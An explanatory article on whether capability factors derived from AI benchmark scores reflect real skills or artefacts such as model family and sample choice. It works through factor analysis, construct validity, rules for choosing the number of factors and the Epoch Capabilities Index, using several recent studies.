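# Capability factors in AI benchmark scores: how to tell a real skill from an artefact of the models tested

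## What is a capability factor, and what would make one real?

A capability factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from how AI models' benchmark scores vary together. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. When testers run the same benchmarks on many models, the models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed for human test scores, condenses this shared variation into one or a few factors. Researchers then usually name the factors after skills, such as reasoning, comprehension or general ability.

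The names given to factors have consequences outside statistics. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the European Union's AI Act puts a model in its "systemic risk" class if it has "high impact capabilities", and lists benchmarks among the tools for judging this. But the calculation that produces a factor from differences in skill will also produce one from models that differ mainly in size or descend from a few common ancestors, and its output doesn't show which of these the factor reflects.

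### From scores to correlations

Capability factors are derived from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) scored 60 language models on 44 benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) took 421 rows and 12 columns from a public leaderboard. A much smaller invented matrix, with five models and three benchmarks, is enough to show how the derivation works.

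| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Q | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| R | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| S | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| T | 80 | 70 | 50 |

To compare two columns, we subtract each column's mean from its scores, multiply each model's two deviations, and add up the products. For mathematics and coding, the sum is 900. Given how widely the two columns spread, the sum could be at most 1,000, so the correlation is 900/1,000, or 0.9. Mathematics and reading correlate at 0.8, and coding and reading at 0.5.

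All three correlations are positive, a pattern called a positive manifold. Zhu's leaderboard data also have this pattern. Among the 96 rows with a score on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, and the mean correlation is 0.79.

### The common-factor model

The usual explanation of such a pattern is the common-factor model. (It is a statistical model, a set of equations, and has nothing to do with the AI models in the rows.) Analysts first standardise each benchmark, so that its scores have mean zero and variance one. With a single factor, the standardised score z of an AI model on benchmark j is then

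z_j = λ_j f + ε_j

Here f is the AI model's position on the factor, the same number for every benchmark. The loading λ_j is how strongly benchmark j depends on the factor. The term ε_j covers everything specific to the benchmark, such as an awkward answer format, mislabelled questions or chance. With several factors, the equation becomes z = Λf + ε, where Λ is a table of loadings with one row per benchmark and one column per factor.

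The assumptions about ε do most of the work. As Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, sets them out, the peculiar parts correlate neither with the factors nor with one another. It follows that two benchmarks can correlate only through the factors they share. Multiply z₁ by z₂ and average over models: every term with an ε in it averages to zero, the average of f² is one, and what remains is λ₁λ₂. For a whole battery, meaning all the benchmarks in one analysis, the same step gives

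Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Σ holds the correlations between benchmarks, Φ the correlations between factors, and Ψ the variances of the peculiar parts.

If three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor, their correlations must be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of each loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that comes from the factor, which is 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49 respectively. This common variance makes up about 65% of the total variance in the three benchmarks.

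An AI model's position on the factor, called its factor score, has to be estimated from its benchmark results. The standard regression method weights the three standardised scores by about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.17, so the benchmark with the highest loading counts most. Even when the loadings are known exactly, the correlation between the estimate and the true position is only about 0.94.

In practice the analyst starts from the correlations and works back to the loadings. Because λ₁λ₂ times λ₁λ₃ divided by λ₂λ₃ leaves λ₁², the square of the first loading is

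0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

and the first loading is 0.9, as it should be. This looks like a discovery, but it isn't one. The University of Toronto's *Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2015), a set of lecture slides, does the count: three unknown loadings, three known correlations, and no equation left over that could fail. Three positive correlations will give back three loadings and a perfect fit whenever none of them is smaller than the product of the other two, whether or not a shared skill lies behind the scores.

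Many sets of correlations break that condition and would require an impossible loading. The invented matrix above is an example, since 0.5 is smaller than 0.9 × 0.8. The factor would have to account for 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.44, or 144%, of the variance in mathematics scores, which is impossible. When the correlations meet the condition, the perfect fit follows automatically, so it is no evidence for a factor.

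A fourth benchmark makes the one-factor model testable, because six correlations and only four loadings leave two restrictions that the data can violate. If the fourth benchmark's loading is 0.6, its correlations with the other three are 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. Three products of correlations then have to agree, and they do, since 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all come to 0.30. If the third and fourth benchmarks had correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.42, the first product would have been 0.43, and one factor would not have been enough to explain all six correlations.

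The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren's grades roughly obeyed these equations, and he concluded that a general intelligence must exist. Shalizi calls the inference "logically fallacious". Other models imply the same equations, so grades that fit them don't prove that a single factor exists, though grades that violated them would rule it out. The equations failed once psychologists used larger and more varied sets of tests, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone responded by allowing several factors. Rival rules for deciding how many factors to keep give different answers.

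### Components are not factors

Some studies of AI benchmarks use principal component analysis instead. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then the sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It makes no assumption about how the scores came about and has no term for variation specific to one benchmark. Kearns describes it as a factor model with the errors set to zero, so that all variance counts as common variance.

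In the worked example, with correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the first principal component has loadings of about 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83, compared with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the factor. It accounts for 76% of the variance instead of 65%. The component includes some of the variation specific to each benchmark, which raises the loading most for the benchmark with the lowest loading.

Maimon and colleagues ran both methods on their 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The two solutions often disagreed beyond the strongest dimension. The congruence coefficient, which measures how alike two sets of loadings are, ranged from 0.29 to 0.93, where 1 means proportional loadings. They favour factors partly because a model's average factor score correlated at 0.73 with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, compared with 0.28 for components. This is weak support because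 it rests on 13 models, and a plain average of the benchmark scores correlated more strongly than either method, at about 0.86. A better argument for factors is that a claim about a shared skill needs a method that separates shared variation from the rest.

### Rotation, and where the names come from

With two or more factors, different sets of loadings can produce the same correlations. Suppose a battery has two mathematics benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. Benchmarks on the same subject correlate at 0.74, and benchmarks on different subjects correlate at 0.24. All three columns below reproduce these correlations exactly. Each pair of numbers gives a benchmark's loadings on the first and second factors.

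| | General factor plus a contrast | Two uncorrelated factors | Two correlated factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmarks | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.85 and 0.14 | 0.86 and 0 |
| Reading benchmarks | 0.70 and −0.50 | 0.14 and 0.85 | 0 and 0.86 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

An analyst who prefers the left-hand column will report a general factor, on which every benchmark loads positively, and a smaller tendency for some models to lean towards mathematics and others towards reading. One who prefers the right-hand column will report two distinct but mildly related skills. No amount of data can show which analyst is right, because both descriptions imply the same scores.

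Statisticians call the move from one column to another a rotation, in which the axes turn while the points stay where they are. Strictly, this describes only the move from the left column to the middle one, since the right-hand column also lets the angle between the axes change. If factors can be rotated so freely, Shalizi asks, "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

Software chooses the rotation by a fixed rule. The varimax rule keeps the factors uncorrelated and favours a table with a few large loadings and many small ones. The oblimin rule favours a similarly simple table but lets the factors correlate. Maimon and colleagues kept their factors uncorrelated, while Zhu let them correlate and found correlations of up to 0.72. Both choices are reasonable, but they are about how to present a result. Principal component analysis avoids the choice only because it defines its axes by variance,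 greatest first, and skills need not line up with the directions of greatest variance.

Researchers name the axes only after the rule has picked them. Even the direction of an axis is arbitrary, since reversing the sign of every loading leaves the correlations unchanged. In the University of Toronto slides' example, students can decide whether the factor is "math ability or math inability".

Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose a label for each factor based on its highest-loading benchmarks, and they state that the labels have no effect on the factors. Some labels fit well, but "Social / Ethical Judgment" has little support. That factor's highest loadings are 0.38, on a benchmark of toxic online comments, and 0.33, on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. A loading of 0.38 means that the factor accounts for about 14% of the variance in that benchmark.

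Factor names also change when other researchers repeat them. Kearns reports that a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues labelled its three factors "Language modeling", "Reasoning" and "Comprehension". Maimon and colleagues summarise the same three as linguistic understanding, reasoning and memorization. By elimination, the factor Kearns reports as "Comprehension" is the one Maimon and colleagues call memorization. A reader who wants to know whether models understand or merely remember would draw opposite conclusions from the two summaries.

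### Construct validity

Psychologists call what is missing construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". No single correct measure of such an attribute exists, so the evidence for it has to come from a network of predictions that tie it to things anyone can observe. If those predictions keep failing, the construct has to be revised or dropped.

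Cronbach and Meehl give an example that fits AI benchmarks closely. An investigator finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities share a large first factor, and interprets it as skill with words. Then a new test, in which people arrange blocks following mimed instructions, also loads strongly on that factor. The investigator calculated the factor correctly but misnamed it. Cronbach and Meehl accept factors as a convenient frame of reference for describing scores, but they write that anyone who calls them "real dimensions" takes on a substantial burden of proof.

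Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described two checks on whether a test measures a distinct trait. Tests of the same trait should correlate even when their methods differ, which is convergent validity. They should also correlate less with tests of other traits, which is discriminant validity, so a test can fail by correlating too highly with those. Their classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the subtest of the same kind from a test of general mental alertness. The data therefore provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait.

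Kearns applies the argument to AI. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with a history quiz, the scores don't justify speaking of a mathematical capability distinct from general benchmark performance. This standard is hard to meet when all the benchmarks correlate strongly with one another (a strong positive manifold). In Zhu's data, four benchmarks meant to represent paid professional work correlate almost as strongly with the academic benchmarks as with one another.

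Campbell and Fiske also warned that every test combines a trait with a method, and that a shared method alone can make scores correlate. Kearns's data consist of 19 subtasks from one benchmark collection, all of them multiple-choice. Without a second format for comparison, the data can't be used to separate out any effect that skill at multiple-choice questions has on the correlations.

### A factor belongs to a set of models

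Correlations describe differences between models, so they depend on which models are in the table. Removing the weakest and strongest models, P and T, from the invented matrix lowers the correlation between mathematics and coding from 0.9 to 0.5, and the correlation between coding and reading from 0.5 to −0.33. The scores of the three remaining models have not changed. Three models are far too few for a serious estimate, but adding more would not remove the dependence, because factors are always estimated from the differences within a particular population of models.

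A capability factor is a dimension along which models differ, not a list of what any one model can do or a part that someone could expect to find inside it. If every model in the set can add two-digit numbers without error, addition contributes nothing to the differences between them, so no factor will reflect it, however much the benchmarks rely on addition.

Shalizi notes that loadings are supposed to describe a population from which the individuals are independent draws. For human subjects that population is fairly clear, but Kearns doubts that language models form one. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the set of models changes quickly. Models, unlike people, also have design settings, such as size, that strongly affect nearly every score. Zhu cautiously claims results only for the frontier configurations that had all twelve scores, where a configuration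 is one model run under one setting.

### Four claims inside the word "real"

Someone who says a capability factor is real could mean any of at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the most modest sense, a factor is real if it recurs, meaning that analysts who take a different set of models find roughly the same loadings. Recurrence rules out a fluke of one sample, but it doesn't show that the factor is a skill. If large models beat small ones on everything, a factor that only reflects size will appear in any set with a wide range of sizes. The factor for a real skill can also fail to recur, if all the models in the new set have that skill to the same degree.

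A stricter requirement is that the factor should mean the same thing in each family of models. The benchmarks should relate to the factor in the same way within each family, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Suppose one developer's models solve coding problems by working them out, while another's have seen most of the solutions in training. Equal coding scores would then measure different things, so the two families' factor scores would not be comparable.

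A factor may also be real in the sense that, once estimated on some benchmarks and models, it predicts scores that were not used to estimate it. Shalizi says factor analysts rarely run this kind of test and have no good reason not to. Its results can also conflict with other evidence. Zhu's rule for counting factors gave only one, but three factors predicted left-out benchmarks better than a single index did, at least with linear prediction methods.

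A further claim is that the factor causes performance, which is how most people understand a phrase like "reasoning ability". Prediction doesn't establish this, since a falling barometer predicts storms without causing them. Cronbach and Meehl considered experiments more powerful here than repeated testing, and gave coaching as an example. If coaching improves both a pupil's intellectual work in school and their test score, that is some evidence that the test measures intellect. If only the test score rises, there is little evidence that it does. The equivalent for AI would be to change a model's training and see which scores move. In the worked example, an intervention that raised only the factor, by one unit, should raise the three standardised scores by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If one score jumped and the other two did not change, the intervention would have changed something specific to that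 benchmark rather than the factor.

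## Which factors have been reported, and why do studies disagree on their number?

Researchers who factor-analyse AI benchmark scores have reported one, three or eight factors. The counts differ partly because the researchers chose different models and benchmarks, and partly because they used different rules for deciding how many factors to keep.

### The factors reported so far

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public benchmark collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Summarising articles and answering questions about a passage loaded on a comprehension factor. Mathematics problems and abstract pattern puzzles loaded on a reasoning factor, and tests of predicting the next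 piece of ordinary text loaded on a language modelling factor.

Before interpreting the factors, the first author labelled every task with the ability it seemed to need. Many tasks loaded on the factor their labels suggested, but some did not. Spotting toxic comments, labelled as comprehension, loaded at 0.83 on reasoning and only 0.11 on comprehension. The language-modelling factor could partly reflect how tasks were scored, or which models had instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions). Its three highest-loading tasks are all scored in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text. Instruction-tuned models tended to score lower on this factor, with a correlation of −0.50, and higher on reasoning.

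In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a much larger analysis, of 591 models on 12 tests. Zhu gives their mean correlation as 0.73. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that they found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac asked in their title whether such results indicate artificial general intelligence or achievement. Achievement here is close to what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. By Krakauer's account, they concluded that the results indicated achievement and found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The size of the general factor doesn't show which it is, because models that had only absorbed different amounts of text could produce the same strong correlations.

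A more recent study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), also found a single factor, using 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Zhu's one-factor result is only partly independent of this one, because both studies took their scores from the same company's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis.

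Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. Scores on a visual puzzle test, in which the model infers the missing piece of a pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm estimate, but the result suggests adding different kinds of test could reveal a second factor.

Maimon and colleagues used a more varied battery, with 25 classification tasks and 19 that require written answers. They labelled their eight factors general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, domain questions, social and ethical judgment, precision and fidelity, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks with the same format often loaded on different factors. For example, a set of graduate-level science questions loaded on graduate-level reasoning, while trivia questions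 loaded on long-document comprehension. Mathematics and story summarisation seem to have little in common, but both loaded on precision and fidelity. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to the exactness both tasks demand, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the loadings.

Results differ for safety benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight of them. They used item response theory, a set of methods for estimating an ability from answers to individual questions, or items. In their version, the probability that a model passes an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This gave each model one estimated ability per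 benchmark. A factor analysis of the 134 models with complete scores then produced three factors.

The largest factor was named refusal strictness. Scores on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The battery therefore lacks a positive manifold, meaning that its benchmarks do not all correlate positively, and a single factor explains only 47% of the variance. The remaining factors, truthfulness and contextual harm, are each based on two benchmarks.

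| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Models per benchmark | Method and rule for the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 1.1 | Maximum likelihood; Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 49 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 1.4 | Principal axis factoring; Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 16 | Principal axis factoring; parallel analysis | 1 |
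| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 8 | Maximum likelihood; parallel analysis | 1 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 | 17 | Minimum residual; fit indices and parallel analysis | 3 |

Among the studies of capability, the two that reported several factors had by far the fewest models per benchmark. A larger and more varied battery can test more skills, so Maimon and colleagues may have found distinctions that ten benchmarks can't show. But correlations from a few dozen models are noisy, and noise can look like extra factors. Maimon and colleagues also used a more permissive rule for deciding how many factors to keep.

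### Rules for keeping factors

Most of the rules use eigenvalues. A principal component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of Zhu's twelve benchmarks add up to 12. The largest is 9.53, or 79% of the total, and the next is 0.91.

The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor should account for more variance than a single benchmark does. But chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. With purely random scores for 60 models on 44 benchmarks, the size of Maimon and colleagues' table, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would exceed 1, and the largest would exceed 3. Their real scores are far from random, but researchers who use the rule could still easily mistake noise for one of the smaller factors.

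Maimon and colleagues also used a cumulative-variance rule, adding factors until they accounted for 85% of the variance. That threshold is a convention, and 80% or 90% would be as easy to defend. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

In the scree test, the analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps the factors that come before the curve flattens. The cutoff is easy to see when the eigenvalues drop from 9.53 to 0.91, but when they decline more gradually, it depends largely on the analyst's judgement.

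Parallel analysis decides how many factors to keep by comparing the eigenvalues of the real data with those of random data. In the procedure described in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of factors in how AI agents behave, the analyst simulates 500 tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is above the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. The study prefers this to the Kaiser rule, which tends to keep too many factors.

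For 96 models and 12 benchmarks, Zhu calculated parallel analysis thresholds of 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second. The observed values were 9.53 and 0.91, so the test keeps one factor. But a first factor this strong makes the test very hard for a second to pass. The 12 eigenvalues sum to 12, so the other eleven share only 2.47, and the second would need 64% of that to reach 1.57. A real but modest second skill could easily fail the test, so this result is weak evidence that no such skill exists.

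The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, weighs how well a factor model fits against how complicated it is. Its formula is

BIC = −2 ln L + q ln n

where L is the likelihood of the scores under the factor model, q is the number of quantities the analyst has to estimate, and n is the number of AI models. The analyst chooses the number of factors with the lowest BIC. With twelve benchmarks, going from three factors to four adds only nine quantities, for a penalty of 9 × ln 96, or about 41. A small improvement in fit can outweigh that. Zhu explains that when benchmarks correlate this strongly, BIC can favour factors that carry very little common variance.

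On Zhu's battery, the five rules give three different factor counts. The cumulative-variance count follows from the two largest eigenvalues, which together make up 87% of the total.

| Rule | Keep a factor if | Factors in Zhu's battery |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | its eigenvalue is above 1 | 1 |
| Scree | it comes before the curve flattens | 1 |
| Cumulative variance | the factors before it account for less than 85% | 2 |
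| Parallel analysis | its eigenvalue beats random data | 1 |
| BIC | adding it lowers the BIC | 4 |

No rule for choosing the number of factors is reliably the strictest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models directly to 5,055 individual test items, where each extra dimension adds about 5,050 quantities to estimate. A third dimension improved BIC's fit term by 22,594 points but added a penalty of about 24,750, so BIC selected two dimensions. Predictions for left-out models kept improving up to four dimensions, the most they tried, though by less each time.

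Parallel analysis of their eight benchmark abilities doesn't give a single answer either. The version based on principal components keeps two factors, while the version matched to their factor-analysis method keeps three. They treat only "at least two" as firm. The thresholds also depend on sample size, because random eigenvalues move closer to 1 as the number of models grows, so smaller factors can pass.

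Fit indices are another check, and measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. By convention, the comparative fit index (CFI) should be above 0.95 and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) below 0.06. Burnell and colleagues chose three factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, but their CFI was only 0.70 and their RMSEA was 0.26. They attributed the poor fit to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which again gave comprehension, reasoning and language modelling as the factors. The result therefore doesn't depend on one statistical technique, but both analyses used the same 29 models. For the safety benchmarks, the CFI rises from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three, while the RMSEA is too high for every number of factors tried.

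### Effective dimensionality

Some researchers avoid picking a whole number. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, summarise a battery by its effective dimensionality:

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here λ stands for the eigenvalues. The result is 1 if one component accounts for all the variance, and 12 if twelve components account for equal shares.

Zhu's battery has an effective dimensionality of about 1.57, assuming for simplicity that the ten smallest eigenvalues are all 0.156. Together with the other two, 9.53 and 0.91, they add up to 12, and the squares of all twelve add up to 91.9. The effective dimensionality is therefore 12²/91.9. (Its match with the threshold in the parallel analysis is a coincidence.) By Sha and Zhao's formula for random data, unrelated scores for 96 models on 12 benchmarks would give about 10.7.

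The battery is therefore close to one-dimensional, but the number is a poor guide to whether a second factor exists, because squaring makes the largest eigenvalue dominate. The result is 1.57, and it would be 1.58 if the eleven smaller eigenvalues were all equal and so showed no sign of a second factor.

Sha and Zhao call effective dimensionality conditional on the population of models, because the eigenvalues come from differences between the models in the table. They calculated it for the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. Across 4,576 models it was 1.7, but in seven subpopulations it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20. When they sorted the models by overall score and moved through the list in groups of 500, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The benchmarks were the same throughout,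 so effective dimensionality can't be a property of the benchmarks alone.

Sha and Zhao treat effective dimensionality as an upper bound, because pass-or-fail data exaggerate the number of dimensions. BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark with 1,140 tasks, has an effective dimensionality of 29 across 153 models, but only eight components explain more variance than they would in random data. When Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, only the first component clearly recurred, and the second recurred marginally. A reader could take 29, eight or one as the number of dimensions, depending on how much evidence they require.

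### What identifies a factor

A factor on its own needs at least three benchmarks to determine its loadings. With two, there is only one correlation from which to estimate two loadings. The two benchmarks behind the truthfulness factor in the safety study correlate at 0.52. Loadings of 0.72 and 0.72 would produce this correlation, and so would 0.90 and 0.58.

Benchmarks for one factor can help estimate the loadings on another if the two factors are correlated. Contextual harm correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65, so the four refusal benchmarks provide some information about the loadings on contextual harm. Truthfulness correlates with refusal strictness at only 0.01, so the same benchmarks provide almost no information about the loadings on truthfulness.

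The two-benchmark factors are also hard to interpret. One of the benchmarks behind truthfulness, Do-Not-Answer, is an odd measure of it because it consists of requests that a model should refuse. The two benchmarks behind contextual harm are the only ones in the battery that score answers by matching strings of text. Their shared scoring method could account for part of their correlation, a problem that Campbell and Fiske warned about. Adding a third benchmark of contextual harm with a different scoring method would help to show how much of the correlation comes from the scoring.

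The number of benchmarks also limits how many factors an analyst can find. An exploratory analysis with p benchmarks and k factors has more unknowns than correlations to estimate them from unless (p − k)² is at least p + k. Eight benchmarks therefore allow at most four factors, and twelve allow at most seven. Studies with twelve or fewer benchmarks could not have reported eight factors, whichever models they tested.

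A study also needs enough models, because every correlation is an estimate. Burnell and colleagues estimated 351 pairwise correlations between 27 tasks from 29 models, Maimon and colleagues estimated 946 from 60 models, and Zhu estimated 66 from 96 models. In Burnell and colleagues' results, the comprehension and reasoning factors correlate at 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.73, so the data are compatible both with two nearly separate skills and with two that overlap heavily.

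Krakauer found a second eigenvalue above 1, the Kaiser rule's threshold for a second factor, among four models from September 2024 onwards on four benchmarks. Random scores for four models would often produce the same result, and Krakauer acknowledges that so few models can't confirm a second factor. Even a larger sample may overstate the evidence if many of its models are related. For example, OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed.

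### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Despite these doubts about the number of factors, one widely cited measure gives each model a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

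score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 2, a model one unit more capable scores 88%. This is a one-factor model with an S-shaped curve in place of the straight line, and α_b does a job similar to that of a loading.

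The single number makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of a complete table. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models link the benchmarks they took. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

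Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really a single number, but they defend treating it as one because the assumption works well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted curves explain 71% of the variance on average. The curves describe the data well, but this doesn't test prediction because they were fitted to the same scores. The index also depends on how people divide up benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers are the same.

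Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before scoring a model, and warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 can have a mathematics index of 160, which means its mathematics results are typical of a model with a general index of 160. These indices are useful for comparing models, but they aren't evidence of separate mathematical or coding factors, because Epoch AI grouped the benchmarks by subject in advance.

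The errors of the one-number model suggest at least one further dimension. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on a software-engineering benchmark and worse on one that requires understanding images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's principal component analysis of essentially the same data, in which the second component combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Burnham jokingly called it "Claudiness". A component that mainly separates one company's models from the rest may reflect how that company trains its models rather than a skill that varies among models in general.

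## How can related models create a factor that no skill explains?

Factor analysis treats each model's row in the score matrix as independent evidence of which benchmarks correlate, but many of the models are related. A developer typically releases a pretrained base model in several sizes, and other people then fine-tune it, merge it with other models or compress it. These models form a model family, whose members score similarly because they share much of their training. Counting them as independent observations is called pseudo-replication, and it can produce a factor even when no skill links the benchmarks.

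### Variation within and between families

A model's distance from the overall average on a benchmark has two parts: the distance from the overall average to its family's average, and the distance from there to the model's own score. Covariance is a correlation before scaling, the average product of the distances on two benchmarks. When we multiply out the parts and average over all models, the mixed terms cancel, because distances from a family's average sum to zero within that family. This leaves

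total covariance = covariance within families + covariance between family averages

Suppose two equally large model families take a mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark. One family averages 50 on both benchmarks and the other averages 70. Within each family, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5, so each variance is 25 and the covariance is 0. The family averages lie 10 points either side of the overall average of 60, which adds 100 to each variance and 100 to the covariance. The correlation across all models is therefore 100/125, or 0.8, even though a model that outscores the rest of its family in mathematics is no more likely than any other to outscore them in reading.

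With only two families, the correlation between family averages must be +1 or −1 (unless the families tie on a benchmark), because two points always lie on a line. If one family had averaged 50 and 70 on the two benchmarks and the other 70 and 50, the correlation across all models would have been −0.8. If the developers' choices affected the two benchmarks independently, either sign would be equally likely, so the correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence for a shared skill, whether each family has ten members or a thousand.

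Adding benchmarks doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose the two families differ by 20, 16, 12 and 8 points on four benchmarks, and scores within each family are again uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 5. The six correlations range from 0.48 to 0.76, and the three products of correlations that must be equal under a one-factor model are all 0.36. One factor fits perfectly, with loadings of 0.89, 0.85, 0.77 and 0.62. A difference between two groups has the same mathematical form as a single factor, so no test of fit to the correlations can tell them apart. The factor scores would mostly reflect which family each model belongs to.

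More model families can create more factors. The families' deviations from the overall average, weighted by family size, add up to zero, so the last family's deviation follows from the others. The covariance between family averages therefore has a rank (number of independent dimensions) of at most one less than the number of families, so six families can create up to five factors.

Differences between families can reflect skill. The better family's developer may have found a training method that improves reasoning, which in turn improves both mathematics and reading. Or the developer may have bought better mathematics data and, separately, fixed a problem with how its models format their answers. We can't tell which happened from only two families, however many models we test from each.

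### The effective number of models

Relatives also make a sample smaller than it looks. The share of a benchmark's variance that lies between families is its intraclass correlation. If each family has m members, and two unrelated benchmarks have intraclass correlations ρx and ρy, kinship multiplies the sampling variance of the correlation between them by

1 + (m − 1)ρxρy

The formula multiplies the two benchmarks' intraclass correlations because a chance agreement between the benchmarks carries over to a model's relatives only to the extent that both scores are similar within families. For 60 models in six families of ten, with both intraclass correlations at 0.8, the inflation is 1 + 9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.76, so the 60 models count as about nine independent ones. Two unrelated benchmarks would rarely correlate beyond ±0.25 by chance among 60 independent models, but they could easily reach ±0.6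 among nine.

Testing more models from the same families hardly helps. Six families of sixteen, or 96 models, still count as only about nine independent models, and adding more fine-tunes to those families could not raise the figure above 6/0.64, or about 9.4. A seventh family of ten models would add the equivalent of about 1.5 independent models.

The effective number depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied how much a score rises when a developer privately tests many variants of a model and submits the best. They used 27 variants as their reference case because Meta had tested that many versions of Llama 4 before one release. Across their scenarios, 27 related variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

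The range is wide because it depends on how strongly the variants correlate, and that correlation can differ from score to score even within one family. Yang and Chen measured sampling errors in the scores of five fine-tunes of a small Qwen model. The errors correlated at 0.90 when all questions from two benchmarks were pooled, but at only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark had under 9% of the questions but contributed about 91% of the sampling variance in that average, and the fine-tunes' results agreed less on it. These correlations reflect the choice of test questions, so they can't be used directly in the formula above. But they suggest estimating the correlation between related models separately for every score in a factor analysis, instead of assuming one value per family.

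### Why the usual checks keep false factors

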